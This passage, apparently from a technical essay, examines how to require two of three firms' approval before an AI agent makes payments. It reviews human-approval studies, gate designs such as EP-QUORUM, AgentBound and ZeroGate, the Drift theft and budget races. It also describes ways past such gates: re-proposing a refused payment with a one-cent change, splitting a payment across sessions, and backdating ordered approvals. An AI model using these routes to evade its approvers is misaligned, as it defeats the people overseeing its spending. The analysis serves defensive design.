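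Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses completed one for 93.5% of these, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Nearly all the others were *primed*, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. Among doses that required a check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

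This is evidence only against primed checks, because independent ones were too rare to assess. Even for primed checks, the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit. Where policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked 416 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, but the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful or had more time. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, so the practice wastes a lot of time if it achieves nothing.

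Other studies leave the question open. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether staff followed the policy. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which accepted that good studies were lacking but maintained that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously.

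A check can fail even when both people look at the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing it was wrong. Emergencies are harder than paying invoices, but in the joint venture's records, as in a hospital's, two signatures would show that two people completed the procedure but not whether either would have caught a mistake.

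### How people answer agents' permission requests

Coding agents provide the most direct evidence on how people approve an AI agent's actions, because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes approval fatigue to repeated requests to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

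Anthropic tested whether people would refuse clearly unsafe commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

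If three treasurers each missed bad payments as often as those testers missed dangerous commands, a two-of-three rule would let through about 95% of bad payments, compared with 86% for a single treasurer. Requiring a majority makes errors more likely when each approver is wrong more often than right. Even requiring all three to approve would let through about 65%.

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have blocked few more commands than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed, so the number blocked would have risen from 937 to 943.

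Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify changing its default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a treasurer. The comparison also doesn't count safe commands that the classifier wrongly blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The results are better evidence about reviewing a stream of routine commands than about reviewing four payments a day.

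People without a software background did better, though still not well, in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who decided on every action allowed 40% of these seven. The approval rate ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have wanted the extra help, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

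Another group in the experiment set standing rules in advance and allowed even more of the unrequested actions, about 60%. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, so they still had to decide later, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

Professional developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so the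 exact percentages matter less than the finding that many developers who review code carefully still often approve some types of action without close review.

The content of a request matters as well as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user had approved a request that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A treasurer who sees only an invoice number and an approve button likewise can't see what their approval will do.

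*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. The venture therefore shouldn't widen the agent's mandate just because its treasurers have approved a hundred similar payments.

### Remedies for diluted responsibility

Critics of joint approval argue that adding approvers makes each one feel less responsible. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues on theoretical grounds that extra staff on a task can make it less reliable because they rely on one another. Schrock accepts the criticism and proposes reserving joint approval for rare, serious actions, recording how long each review takes, and showing later approvers what earlier ones decided. The tests of the draft cover its software and not whether these measures make people more careful, but other research is relevant to all three.

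Evidence is mixed on whether approvers are more careful when they are asked rarely. Anthropic's testers did better before they had seen many requests, but even then they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer handled eight safe actions for a third group, leaving participants to decide on the other ten. These participants allowed 46% of the unrequested actions, so they were not noticeably stricter than people who decided on all 18. However, ten requests in one sitting is still frequent, so this result may not apply to approvers who are asked rarely.

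*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year as units where every drug was checked. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, so the result may reflect how willingly units report errors.

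Review times can expose the worst cases. A treasurer who approves a payment two seconds after opening it hasn't compared the invoice with the delivery note. A long review time doesn't prove attention, though, because the treasurer may have been doing something else. The times also come from the system that runs the approval process, so Schrock advises treating them sceptically unless the system's operator has signed them. In a related finding, people in the monitoring experiments worked harder when they expected individual feedback, but that feedback was about the failures they found, not the time they took.

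For approvals in sequence, Schrock has each approver sign a hash of the previous approver's complete signed approval. The second approver therefore can't sign until the first has finished, but could still sign without reading anything. Showing earlier decisions makes it harder for the agent to tell the approvers different stories, but it also primes later approvers, so their checks are no longer independent. Nearly all the required checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed were primed. The venture could avoid most of this conflict by showing every treasurer the same evidence and any refusals, but hiding approvals until each treasurer has decided. Approvals are the ones to hide because seeing one might lead a treasurer to approve a bad payment, whereas seeing a refusal might only delay a good one.

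*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring attention by sending reviewers test proposals that contain a serious error and blocking them before they take effect. Anthropic did much the same with its testers. The joint venture could plant false invoices and give each treasurer their own results. A treasurer as inattentive as the testers would probably miss the first one. But for the firms to be 95% confident that a treasurer misses no more than 5%, the treasurer would have to catch 59 in a row, which would take more than a year at one planted invoice a week.

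## The decision procedure, step by step

The gate applies all these rules when the agent proposes a payment, and again whenever a firm answers. It takes the request and the recorded approvals and refusals, and returns *eligible*, *pending* or *refused*. A pending payment stays blocked, but further approvals could release it.

```
decide(request, records, now)
   on any error or missing input: return REFUSED, "cannot decide"

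1  Fix the action
   a = canonical form of request

2  Load the policy
   P = the policy for a, from the gate's own store

3  Discard approvals that do not count
   able  = firms whose current delegation covers a
           and that have not refused a
   valid = approvals in records that
             have a valid signature from an approver for their firm,
             name exactly a and P,
             are unexpired, unused and not withdrawn,
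             and come from a firm in able

4  Test distinctness
   remove from valid any approval by whoever proposed or requested a
   approved = firms in valid, counting each person and key once

5  Apply the threshold rule
   if P.rule(able) is no: return REFUSED, "too few firms can approve"
   enough = P.rule(approved)

6  Check limits and prohibitions
   if a is prohibited: return REFUSED, "prohibited"
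   if a exceeds what remains of a limit: return REFUSED, "over limit"

7  Return the result
   if now is past the deadline for a: return REFUSED, "too late"
   if enough: return ELIGIBLE
   return PENDING, "needs" the firms that would complete the rule
```

The policy in step 2 must come from a source the agent can't change. If the gate accepted a policy that arrived with the approvals, the agent could attach one that requires only one approval.

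Step 4 can give different answers when one person may approve for two firms. Suppose Ana approves for both North and East, and Ben approves only for North. The gate finds one firm if it counts Ana for North, but two if it counts her for East. The venture can avoid this by letting each person approve for only one firm.

Step 5 applies the threshold rule twice. It first checks whether the firms that could still approve would be enough, which distinguishes a pending payment from one that can no longer be authorised. It then checks whether the firms that have approved are enough.

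The gate can also run step 6 before it contacts anyone, so that no treasurer reviews a prohibited payment. It still has to repeat the step at the end, because other payments may have used up the limit in the meantime.

### The €80,000 payment

The agent proposes paying €80,000 to a supplier on West's list. East has delegated authority only up to €50,000, so the firms in `able` are North and West. Two firms are enough under the rule, and the gate starts collecting approvals:

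| Event | Firms whose approval counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes the payment | none | pending, needs North and West |
| North approves | North | pending, needs West |
| East approves | North | pending, needs West |
| West approves | North, West | eligible |

East's approval is genuine, and a gate that only counted signatures would release the payment as soon as the approval arrived. The procedure discards it in step 3 because an approval can't extend East's delegation. It returns the pending result with a reason, so the venture knows to contact West.

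If West refuses, only North remains in `able`, and the gate refuses the payment without waiting for the deadline. If the supplier isn't on West's list, the gate refuses the payment at the start, before any treasurer spends time on the invoice.

East could also raise its limit to €100,000 while the payment is pending. The next run would then put East in `able`, count its earlier approval and find the payment eligible, although nobody had approved it since the change. This may be acceptable because East both gave the approval and raised the limit, but its treasurer may have signed believing that the approval had no effect. The venture can require a fresh approval in such cases by having each approval record the version of the delegation it relies on.

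### EP-QUORUM's policy and checks

Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft specifies much of steps 3 to 5 in detail. In revision 04, from September 2026, the venture's policy could look like this:

```
{ "mode": "threshold",
  "required": 2,
  "approvers": [
    {"role": "north_treasurer", "approver": "north-01"},
    {"role": "east_treasurer",  "approver": "east-01"},
    {"role": "west_treasurer",  "approver": "west-01"} ],
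  "distinct_humans": true,
  "window_sec": 900 }
```

`window_sec` sets the maximum time between the first approval and any later one. The default is 900 seconds (15 minutes). Two optional fields apply only to ordered approvals. `ordered_chain` requires each approval to contain a cryptographic link to the one before it, and `ordered_chain_profile` specifies the version of that link.

Schrock requires the gate to obtain the whole policy from an authenticated source outside the set of approvals. It then runs ten checks and accepts the set only if every applicable check passes. The draft lists 11 test cases for software that implements them. Two must pass, one with three ordered approvals out of three and one with any two out of three. The other nine must fail, and each targets a different check:

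| Check | Test case that must fail |
|---|---|
| The policy is well formed | none listed |
| Every signature is valid | One signature is invalid |
| Every approval is for this action | One approval is for another action |
| Every approver is on the roster in the stated role | Someone outside the roster signs correctly |
| The approvers' identifiers differ, and none is the initiator's | One person fills two places |
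| The approvers' keys differ | One key signs under two identifiers |
| There are enough approvals | There are too few |
| Ordered approvals follow the roster, with increasing signing times | The approvals are out of order |
| Each ordered approval links to the one before, if the policy requires it | One link is wrong |
| All approvals fall within the time window | One falls outside it |

None of the 11 cases includes a malformed policy or an initiator who approves their own action. The venture should add cases for both, as well as cases that test its own rules, such as one with two approvers from the same firm.

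The €80,000 payment passes all ten checks with approvals from North and East, because no check compares the amount with East's delegation. Schrock describes a pass as evidence of approval and leaves the authorisation decision to whoever relies on it. The venture could discard East's approval before running the checks. It could also keep a separate policy for payments above €50,000 that lists only North and West on the roster and requires both to approve. The roster check would then reject East's approval.

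The checks also return only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", so the gate needs its own logic to identify pending payments.

### Checking approvals on arrival and again at the end

Under the draft, the system that collects approvals tests each one as it arrives. It checks the action, roster, approver's identifier, time window, signature and, where relevant, order. If any check fails, the system rejects the approval with a named reason, such as `action_mismatch`, and doesn't store it. A treasurer who has approved an outdated version of the payment therefore finds out immediately and can review the current one.

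The system that carries out the action must rerun all ten checks on the stored set. Schrock requires this because that system has no guarantee that the collector applied the earlier tests honestly. In the joint venture, a compromised collector could store two approvals from one treasurer, and the recheck would reject them.

The draft's tests on arrival omit two of the final tests, which check that the approvals use different keys and that none comes from the initiator. Suppose North's treasurer and deputy are both on the roster and someone has mistakenly enrolled one key for both. If both approve, followed by East, the collector can store all three approvals. The final recheck then fails because two of them share a key, even though approvals from North's treasurer and East would have been enough. This error is safe but could delay a legitimate payment, so the venture's collector should also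 run the two missing tests on arrival.

### Why one bad signature fails the whole set

The general procedure discards an invalid approval and counts the rest, while EP-QUORUM's final recheck rejects the whole set if any approval is invalid. Both require two valid approvals, so EP-QUORUM's stricter rule doesn't raise the threshold. It is better for detecting faults and keeping clear records.

An honest, working collector rejects invalid signatures, so if one appears in the stored set, the collector has probably malfunctioned or somebody has altered the set. Stopping gives the venture a chance to investigate before the money leaves. The strict rule also means that every approval in an accepted set is valid. If the gate accepted North's and East's approvals alongside a forged one from West, an auditor might later conclude that West had agreed. Under the strict rule, verifiers also don't have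 to agree on which records to ignore.

The disadvantage is that one extra record, even a genuine one, can block a payment. Suppose North and East approve a €40,000 payment within five minutes and West approves it 15 minutes later. If the collector wrongly adds West's approval to the set, the window check fails, even though all three firms support the payment.

The venture can limit this problem by submitting only the required approvals to the final recheck. If the recheck still fails, the gate should hold the payment while somebody finds the cause and rebuilds the set from the original approvals. It shouldn't record the failure as a refusal, because no firm has refused.

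### The flaw in ordered approvals

An ordered rule is useful when a later approver relies on an earlier one. West might want North to compare the invoice with the delivery before West looks at the payment. Signing times can't prove that North did this first, because whoever prepares the records can enter false times.

In revision 03, from July 2026, Schrock tried to prove the order of the approvals with a chain of hashes. Each approver signed a text called a context, and each context after the first contained the hash of the previous one. According to that revision, not even the system's operator could reorder or backdate the approvals without invalidating a signature.

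The flaw was that the hash covered the text but not the signature, and the text exists before anyone signs it. A dishonest operator could therefore do the following:

1. Write the text for North to sign and compute its hash.
2. Write the text for West, including that hash.
3. Get West's signature.
4. Get North's signature hours later.
5. Present the approvals with North's first and suitable false times.

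Every link and signature would be correct, although West had signed before North reviewed anything.

In revision 04, Schrock hashes the complete earlier approval instead, including its signature:

link = SHA-256(label, zero byte, North's complete signed approval)

The label is fixed text that keeps this hash from being confused with hashes made for other purposes. Nobody can produce North's signature without North's key, so nobody can finish the text for West until North has signed. Replacing North's signature with a different valid one also breaks the link, so West would have to sign again.

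Old chains can't be converted by relabelling them, because West's signature doesn't cover the new link. The gate also has to require the new link in its own policy, because if it relied on the fields in the records, somebody could delete those fields and present the approvals as an ordinary ordered set. Besides the 11 listed cases, the test collection now includes approvals signed in reverse order with the old links, with and without the new label. Verifiers must reject these when the policy requires the new chain.

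The repaired chain proves that one signature depends on another, but not when either approver signed. No formal proof covers this chain, and an earlier formal analysis of a fixed two-of-two case doesn't apply to it.

The flaw also shows that the specification is still provisional. It is one author's draft, without IETF endorsement, and it expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Nobody has yet built an independent implementation, which might have exposed the flaw sooner.

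### Other ways to reach a decision

Other designs for agents cover more of the decision than EP-QUORUM but say less about counting approvals. They include AgentBound, which Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose for checking actions against several sources of rules. The table shows where each design could accommodate the venture's two-firm rule:

| Source | An action can run when | Place for the two-firm count |
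|---|---|---|
| Besanson | All constraints pass and a person approves any escalated action in time | The component that contacts people |
| *Bounded Agents* | Six conditions hold | The service that issues approval tokens |
| *Overlaying Governance* | The agent has a valid chain of delegation and an active session in the right scope | The check before a delegation enters the graph |
| Blackburn and colleagues | Ten conditions hold | The organisation's authority record |
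| Kaul and colleagues | Three sources of rules permit it and all obligations are met | An obligation to obtain approval |

#### All conditions at once

*Bounded Agents* has the simplest structure. The agent must have a verified identity, the action must fall within its scope and budgets, and the request must belong to the current task. The action must also have any required approval, match the declared purpose and leave a record. If the gate can't reach the record store, it denies the action. *DelegateGuard* (2026) likewise denies an action if any of six tests fails, but the tests concern the agent's grant, not human approval.

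In *Bounded Agents*, an action needs approval if its impact score exceeds a threshold:

impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × reach + w₃ × data sensitivity

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum can hide a serious risk in one of them. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a payment that scores 1 for irreversibility and 0.2 for the other two factors has an impact of about 0.47, so it needs no approval. The joint venture's agreement requires two firms to approve every exceptional payment, and its gate should apply that rule whatever the score.

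When an action needs approval, the gate accepts a single-use token tied to that exact action, its parameters and the session. There is only one token, so the approval service would have to count the firms' approvals before issuing it.

The paper reports 24 attempts to reach a prohibited outcome, including some that reused, altered or delayed approval tokens. The gate blocked 23 of them. The other attempt read confidential data in one session and sent it out in another, which worked because the gate tracks actions only within a session. An agent could split an €80,000 invoice across two sessions in the same way, so step 6 must use the venture's complete payment history.

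If the gate simply requires every condition to hold, it treats a missing approval as a denial. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while facing attacks, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gate denied every action that needed approval. It fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved actions that lacked only approval. Returning a pending result and requesting approval would therefore have recovered about five points, at least with a person who always said yes.

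#### More than yes and no

In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), the gate can execute an action, deny it, request approval or prompt the agent for an alternative. If an action passes through several agents and any of them requires approval, the whole action needs it, so an agent can't avoid the requirement by delegating the work.

ChainIT's design has even more outcomes. Blackburn and colleagues give eight examples, from "allow" to "prohibit", and each organisation can define its own set. "Step-up" is closest to pending, because it requires further approvals before the payment is evaluated again. The three firms would have to agree on these definitions, because otherwise one firm might use "hold" for what another calls "reject".

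Before the payment leaves, ten conditions must hold:

```
MayCommit =
    the person or agent is authenticated
and the authority is currently valid
and the evidence is acceptable
and the compliance decision permits the payment
and the final outcome is "allow"
and the status information is recent enough
and the amount is reserved
and the required approvals are present
and the transaction's hash matches
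and the single-use permit is valid and unused
```

Each approver needs their own authority for the transaction, which would exclude East's approval of €80,000. The reservation and the single-use permit protect the interval between decision and payment, which the general procedure doesn't cover. ChainIT's test is therefore the most complete of the five for payments, though Blackburn and colleagues, who work for the vendor, don't report trying it out.

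#### The most restrictive verdict wins

AgentBound combines verdicts from the agent's delegated permissions, the owner's rules and the site where the action takes place. Each verdict is permit, review or deny, and the most restrictive one applies. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, an agent's token permits it to launch an advertising campaign but the owner's rules require a review, so a person must review the campaign before it launches. That person's approval satisfies the review but couldn't override a denial based on the agent's permissions.

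This works well for combining different kinds of check, because a prohibition should block a payment even if two firms have approved it. But applying it to the firms' own decisions would require all three firms to approve a payment, when the rule requires only two. If the gate treated East's €50,000 limit as a "deny", East would block the €80,000 payment that North and West may authorise together. The gate should count the firms' approvals first and then combine that result with the other checks.

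AgentBound also produces a signed receipt that identifies the permissions and rules behind each decision, so an auditor can rerun the decision. Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

#### A loop that includes people

Besanson's SARC places the decision inside the agent's working loop. When the agent proposes an action, a gate first checks it against the hard constraints and aborts the run if it violates one. The gate then checks for conditions that require a person's ruling and, if it finds any, waits up to a fixed time for an answer. The run ends if nobody answers, and the agent makes a new plan if the person refuses.

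An agent could use that new plan to propose the same payment again. The loop has no rule against this, so the venture's gate should look up earlier refusals by payee and invoice as well as by exact hash. If it checked only the hash, the agent could change the amount by one cent and propose the payment again.

A person may also modify the action, in which case SARC runs the new version through the checks from the beginning. Joint approval must restart in the same way, because if West's treasurer corrected the amount, North would have approved only the old one.

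#### A graph of current permissions

In *Overlaying Governance*, the *Agent Controller Engine* maintains the delegation graph. It adds or removes links as delegations and sessions change, and enforcement points consult it before each action. Ibrahim and Li prove that the graph permits an agent to use a resource only if the agent has an active session in the right scope and a valid chain of delegation from someone with permission for that resource. The proof guarantees only one such person, and it does not show that a program recording a two-firm quorum in the graph has counted correctly.

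### How long the software takes

Published measurements put the decision itself at a few milliseconds or less:

| Source | Median | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Agents* | 0.049 ms | All six conditions, in one process on an idle laptop |
| *Bounded Agents* | 0.057 ms | The same test, including an approval token |
| *Overlaying Governance* | about 2 to 7 ms | Permission checks in OpenFGA on a laptop, with up to about 786,000 stored relations |

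These figures can't be used to compare the designs directly. The times from *Bounded Agents* exclude network traffic, fetching policies from another machine and writing evidence to storage. In 99% of calls without a token, the decision took no more than 0.24 ms. When the laptop was also doing other work, the median rose to between 0.083 and 0.091 ms.

In *Overlaying Governance*, each test mixed 800 permission checks with 200 updates to the graph. The median update took about 4.5 to 9.4 ms. Some checks were much slower than the median, especially in large graphs, where adding the agent rules roughly doubled the average time. None of the tests involved counting approvals from several people.

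Besanson assumed the figure of 21 ms per step for a simulation rather than measuring it, so it shouldn't appear in such comparisons. Besanson also gives a further reason to keep language models out of the decision: a strong model can take tens of seconds to answer.

A complete recheck after every approval therefore adds little delay. Even if the gate took 100 ms for each of the four runs in the €80,000 example, the total would be only 0.4 seconds.

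### How long the people take

Besanson models people who rule on an agent's actions as a queue. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each of c operators can handle an average of μ per hour. The operators' load ρ and the mean wait W before a review starts are

ρ = λ / (cμ)

W = P / (cμ − λ)

where P is the chance that all operators are busy when a request arrives. As the load approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit.

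In SARC's simulated procurement task, about 160 requests went to people for every 1,000 orders. Two operators averaged six minutes per review and were busy about 42% of the time, which corresponds to 8.4 requests per hour and a mean wait of 1.3 minutes.

If each action needs k reviews from the same two operators, the number of reviews is k times as large:

| Reviews per action | Load | Mean wait before a review starts |
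|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 1.3 minutes |
| 2 | 84% | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 126% | grows without limit |

Doubling the reviews makes the wait about 11 times as long. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes any free operator can take the next review, while joint approval requires two different people. With only two operators, both must review every action, and each has a separate queue with a mean wait of about 32 minutes. An action must wait for whichever operator finishes last, so it takes about 52 minutes on average, including the reviews.

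Adding a third operator, so that any two can approve, reduces the load to 56% and the wait, by Besanson's formula, to 1.4 minutes. Halving the number of requests instead reduces the wait to 1.3 minutes. An agent that knows the rules could help by making fewer proposals that need a ruling.

In Besanson's procurement example, people have ten minutes to rule on a large order before the gate denies it. Besanson compares this limit with the mean wait before a review starts, which makes the system look safer than it is because reviews also take time, and some take much longer than average. Under the model's assumptions, about a quarter of requests would miss the limit even with one review per action. If two operators had to review every action, more than three quarters would miss it. A venture should therefore base its deadline on the share of requests that would finish in time.

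Queues matter less for the joint venture's treasurers, who review only about four payments a day each. Most of their delay comes from meetings, travel and other work. Suppose each treasurer takes two hours on average to answer, and response times vary randomly as in Besanson's model. If the venture asks all three at once, it gets the second answer after an average of 1 hour 40 minutes. But the €80,000 payment needs both North and West, and getting both answers takes three hours on average, more than a million times as long as a 7 ms permission check.

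EP-QUORUM's default window would make such a payment hard to complete, because once North or West has approved, the other would answer within 15 minutes only about 12% of the time. The venture could set a longer window or have the treasurers agree on a time to review payments. It should also avoid an ordered rule unless one firm relies on the other's review, because asking West only after North has approved would raise the average time to get both approvals from three hours to four.

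## Approvals that expire, are used up or are withdrawn

The gate's finding that a payment is eligible holds only at the moment of the check. Suppose North and West approve a payment in the morning and the agent sends it to the bank in the afternoon. By then an approval may have expired, another payment may have used up the budget, or West may have withdrawn its approval. In *ZeroGate*, a gate design from the company Ond Holdings, Wang (2026) separates approving an action, admitting it and executing it, and warns that success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next.

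### Approvals must be valid at the same time

Let S(t) be the set of principals whose approvals are valid at time t. If f is the threshold rule, an action can run at time t only if

f(S(t)) = yes

Even under a monotone rule, the passage of time can turn a yes into a no, because each expiry removes a member from S(t).

Suppose each approval lasts four hours. North approves at 9:00 and West at 12:30, so the payment is eligible from 12:30 until North's approval expires at 13:00. If West approves at 13:30 instead, the two approvals never overlap and the payment stays pending. If East then approves at 15:00, the payment is eligible from 15:00 until West's approval expires at 17:30.

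EP-QUORUM's 15-minute window limits only the time between approvals, so without an expiry time, two approvals given five minutes apart could release a payment a year later. An expiry time prevents this and also limits the time between approvals, because two four-hour approvals can't both be valid if they were given five hours apart. The venture could therefore drop the 15-minute window. If the second treasurer takes two hours on average to answer, the chance of an answer before the first approval expires is about 86% if approvals last four hours and 98% if they last eight.

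The longer an approval lasts, the more time there is for circumstances to change. Just before sending the payment, the gate should rerun the whole decision procedure to catch any change in its records, such as a lower limit or a new policy. Expiry also protects against changes that nobody has recorded, such as a supplier's insolvency.

Wang tested rechecking on 1,460 constructed requests, of which a gate should have refused 1,360. ZeroGate's evaluator allowed none of these, while a version of the policy without the checks for changed policy, state or revocation allowed 240. Wang wrote the requests and the expected answers, so these numbers depend on the choice of cases. A recheck also needs current records. ZeroGate compares each approval with a local copy of the policy, so an outdated approval still matches if the copy is outdated too.

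The gate must take the time from a clock that the agent can't change, and must read it after any wait for database access. An earlier version of ZeroGate read the time before this wait, so an approval could expire during the wait and still pass. Wang found the fault in testing, fixed it and repeated the experiments. When the approver's device and the gate use different clocks, the gate should also subtract a margin for the difference.

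### The Drift theft

Drift Protocol, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, had a Security Council of five members, any two of whom could change the platform's settings. On 1 April 2026, attackers used approvals that two members had signed earlier to take control, then withdrew about $285 million, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026).

An ordinary Solana transaction expires roughly 90 seconds after signing, as Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains. Signers who need longer can use a *durable nonce*, a stored value that replaces the part of the transaction that expires. The transaction then stays valid until somebody changes the stored value. Solana's *Durable Nonces* presents this as useful for wallets with several signers, because one can sign now and the others later. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces* specifies that nobody may use the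 same nonce twice, so each signed transaction works only once.

BlockSec reconstructed the preparations from public blockchain records and Drift's own timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appeared, two of them linked to council members, which indicated that two members had already signed |
| 27 March | Drift changed the council's membership, which invalidated those signatures |
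| By 30 March | Another such account appeared, linked to a member of the new council, which indicated that the attackers had two approvals again |
| 1 April | About a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal, the attackers submitted two signed transactions and took control |

The attackers then made their own token acceptable as collateral, inflated its price, and borrowed real assets against it in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

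Accounts differ on some details. Fortune (2026) gave the loss as $280 million and quoted a statement in which Drift blamed an attack involving durable nonces. BlockSec, writing two days after the theft, thought the attackers had used phishing or misleading requests to get the signatures, while Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* describes compromised devices. They agree that two members signed in advance and that the attackers used the signatures later.

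A short expiry would have made this attack much harder, because the attackers would have had to submit each signature within about 90 seconds instead of holding both in secret until a convenient day. The change of membership correctly cancelled the first signatures, but the attackers replaced them within three days. BlockSec suggests the change may have helped them, because signers expect administrative requests at such times.

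BlockSec also recommends a *timelock*, a compulsory delay between approval and effect, which Drift had set to zero. An expiry time sets the latest moment at which an action can run, and a timelock sets the earliest:

time the gate received the last required approval + delay ≤ t ≤ earliest expiry

The delay has to start when the gate receives the approvals. If it started when the members signed, Drift's attackers could have waited it out in secret. The joint venture could use a one-day delay for changes to the agent's mandate, as long as the approvals remain valid for more than a day and the gate notifies all three firms of the pending change. A delay on ordinary invoices would slow them down and protect much less.

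A Drift signer who became suspicious could not withdraw their approval, because only whoever controlled the nonce could cancel the signature by changing the stored value. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Solana developers have proposed removing durable nonces, but not before May 2027 and only once a replacement exists.

### Two payments from one budget

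Suppose €150,000 remains in the joint budget and North and West have approved two payments of €80,000. Two copies of the gate process them at the same time:

| Step | First payment | Second payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate reads a balance of €150,000 | |
| 2 | | The gate reads a balance of €150,000 |
| 3 | The gate releases €80,000 | |
| 4 | | The gate releases €80,000 |

Each payment fits the balance that the gate read, but together they exceed the budget by €10,000. The same kind of race could let one set of approvals release a payment twice. Reserving the amount first, as ChainIT's protocol does, helps only if checking the balance and reserving the money form one *atomic* operation. This means that the database performs all of its steps or none, and that no other operation can change the balance in between:

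```
begin transaction
   if this payment has already used its approvals: stop
   if spent + reserved + amount > limit: stop
   reserved = reserved + amount
   mark the approvals as used
   write a receipt
commit
```

The first payment leaves €70,000 unreserved, so the second one stops.

The joint venture does better to reserve money for a payment only once its approvals are complete. If the gate reserved money for every proposal, a faulty agent could tie up the whole budget with payments that nobody will approve. Waiting means that treasurers may review a payment the budget can no longer cover, but this wastes only some of their time, and the approval screen can warn them when pending payments exceed the balance.

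Wang tested both kinds of race with eight processes sharing one database. When all eight presented the same single-use approval, ZeroGate admitted one. When they presented eight different approvals against a quota of three, it admitted three. Wang ran each race once, so the results illustrate the mechanism but can't show how reliable it is. Two gates with separate databases could still each accept a copy of the same approval, so the venture needs a single record of used approvals and reserved money.

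### From approval to dispatch

ZeroGate and AID-Guard, which Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, describe, both put a single-use permit between approval and effect, but they reserve and consume it at different points:

| Stage | ZeroGate | AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | An issuer signs a short-lived pass for one exact action | A user signs a list of permitted actions, and the system ties each proposal to one transaction |
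| Reserve | No separate step | The system reserves quota and issues a single-use permit |
| Consume | One database transaction checks the pass, marks it as used, deducts quota and writes a receipt | The component that holds the service's credentials claims the permit |
| Send | The trusted client sends the request after the transaction commits | The same component checks the exact request and the service's current state, then sends it |

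ZeroGate's order is simpler and doesn't leave money reserved for a permit that goes unused. AID-Guard repeats its checks at each stage and tracks the request after sending it, which matters more for payments.

Both designs start from a single authority, either one issuer or one user. The joint venture would have to count the firms' approvals before the system issues a permit and again when the system consumes it. Otherwise West could withdraw between the two steps and the permit would still work, because it would not record the withdrawal.

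Issuing passes early can shorten the final step. In 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, ZeroGate's final step took less than 12 milliseconds in 95% of cases when the pass was ready in advance. When the system had to request the pass then, that figure ranged from 25 to 334 milliseconds, depending on the load. But the whole process took longer on average with advance passes, because each pass waited for the rest of its batch. For the venture, saving milliseconds wouldn't justify giving the approvals more time to become outdated.

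Tong and colleagues tested AID-Guard with 44 attacks submitted directly by a fully compromised agent. It blocked all 44 and admitted 44 matching legitimate requests. It raised the median time per action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds.

Single use also reduced the amount of ordinary work agents finished. On 48 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, one model completed 41 without AID-Guard and 20 with it, while another completed 42 without it and 25 with it. Most of the additional failures occurred because the agent called a permitted tool with details that differed from the approved list. In a later run, Tong and colleagues allowed some variation in the details and up to three uses of each entry. The models then completed 22 and 26 tasks, compared with 12 and 17 under exact single use in the same run, and none of the 864 attack trials caused an unsafe effect. An invoice has a fixed amount and account, so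 exact single-use approval suits the venture's payments better than open-ended office tasks.

### When the bank doesn't answer

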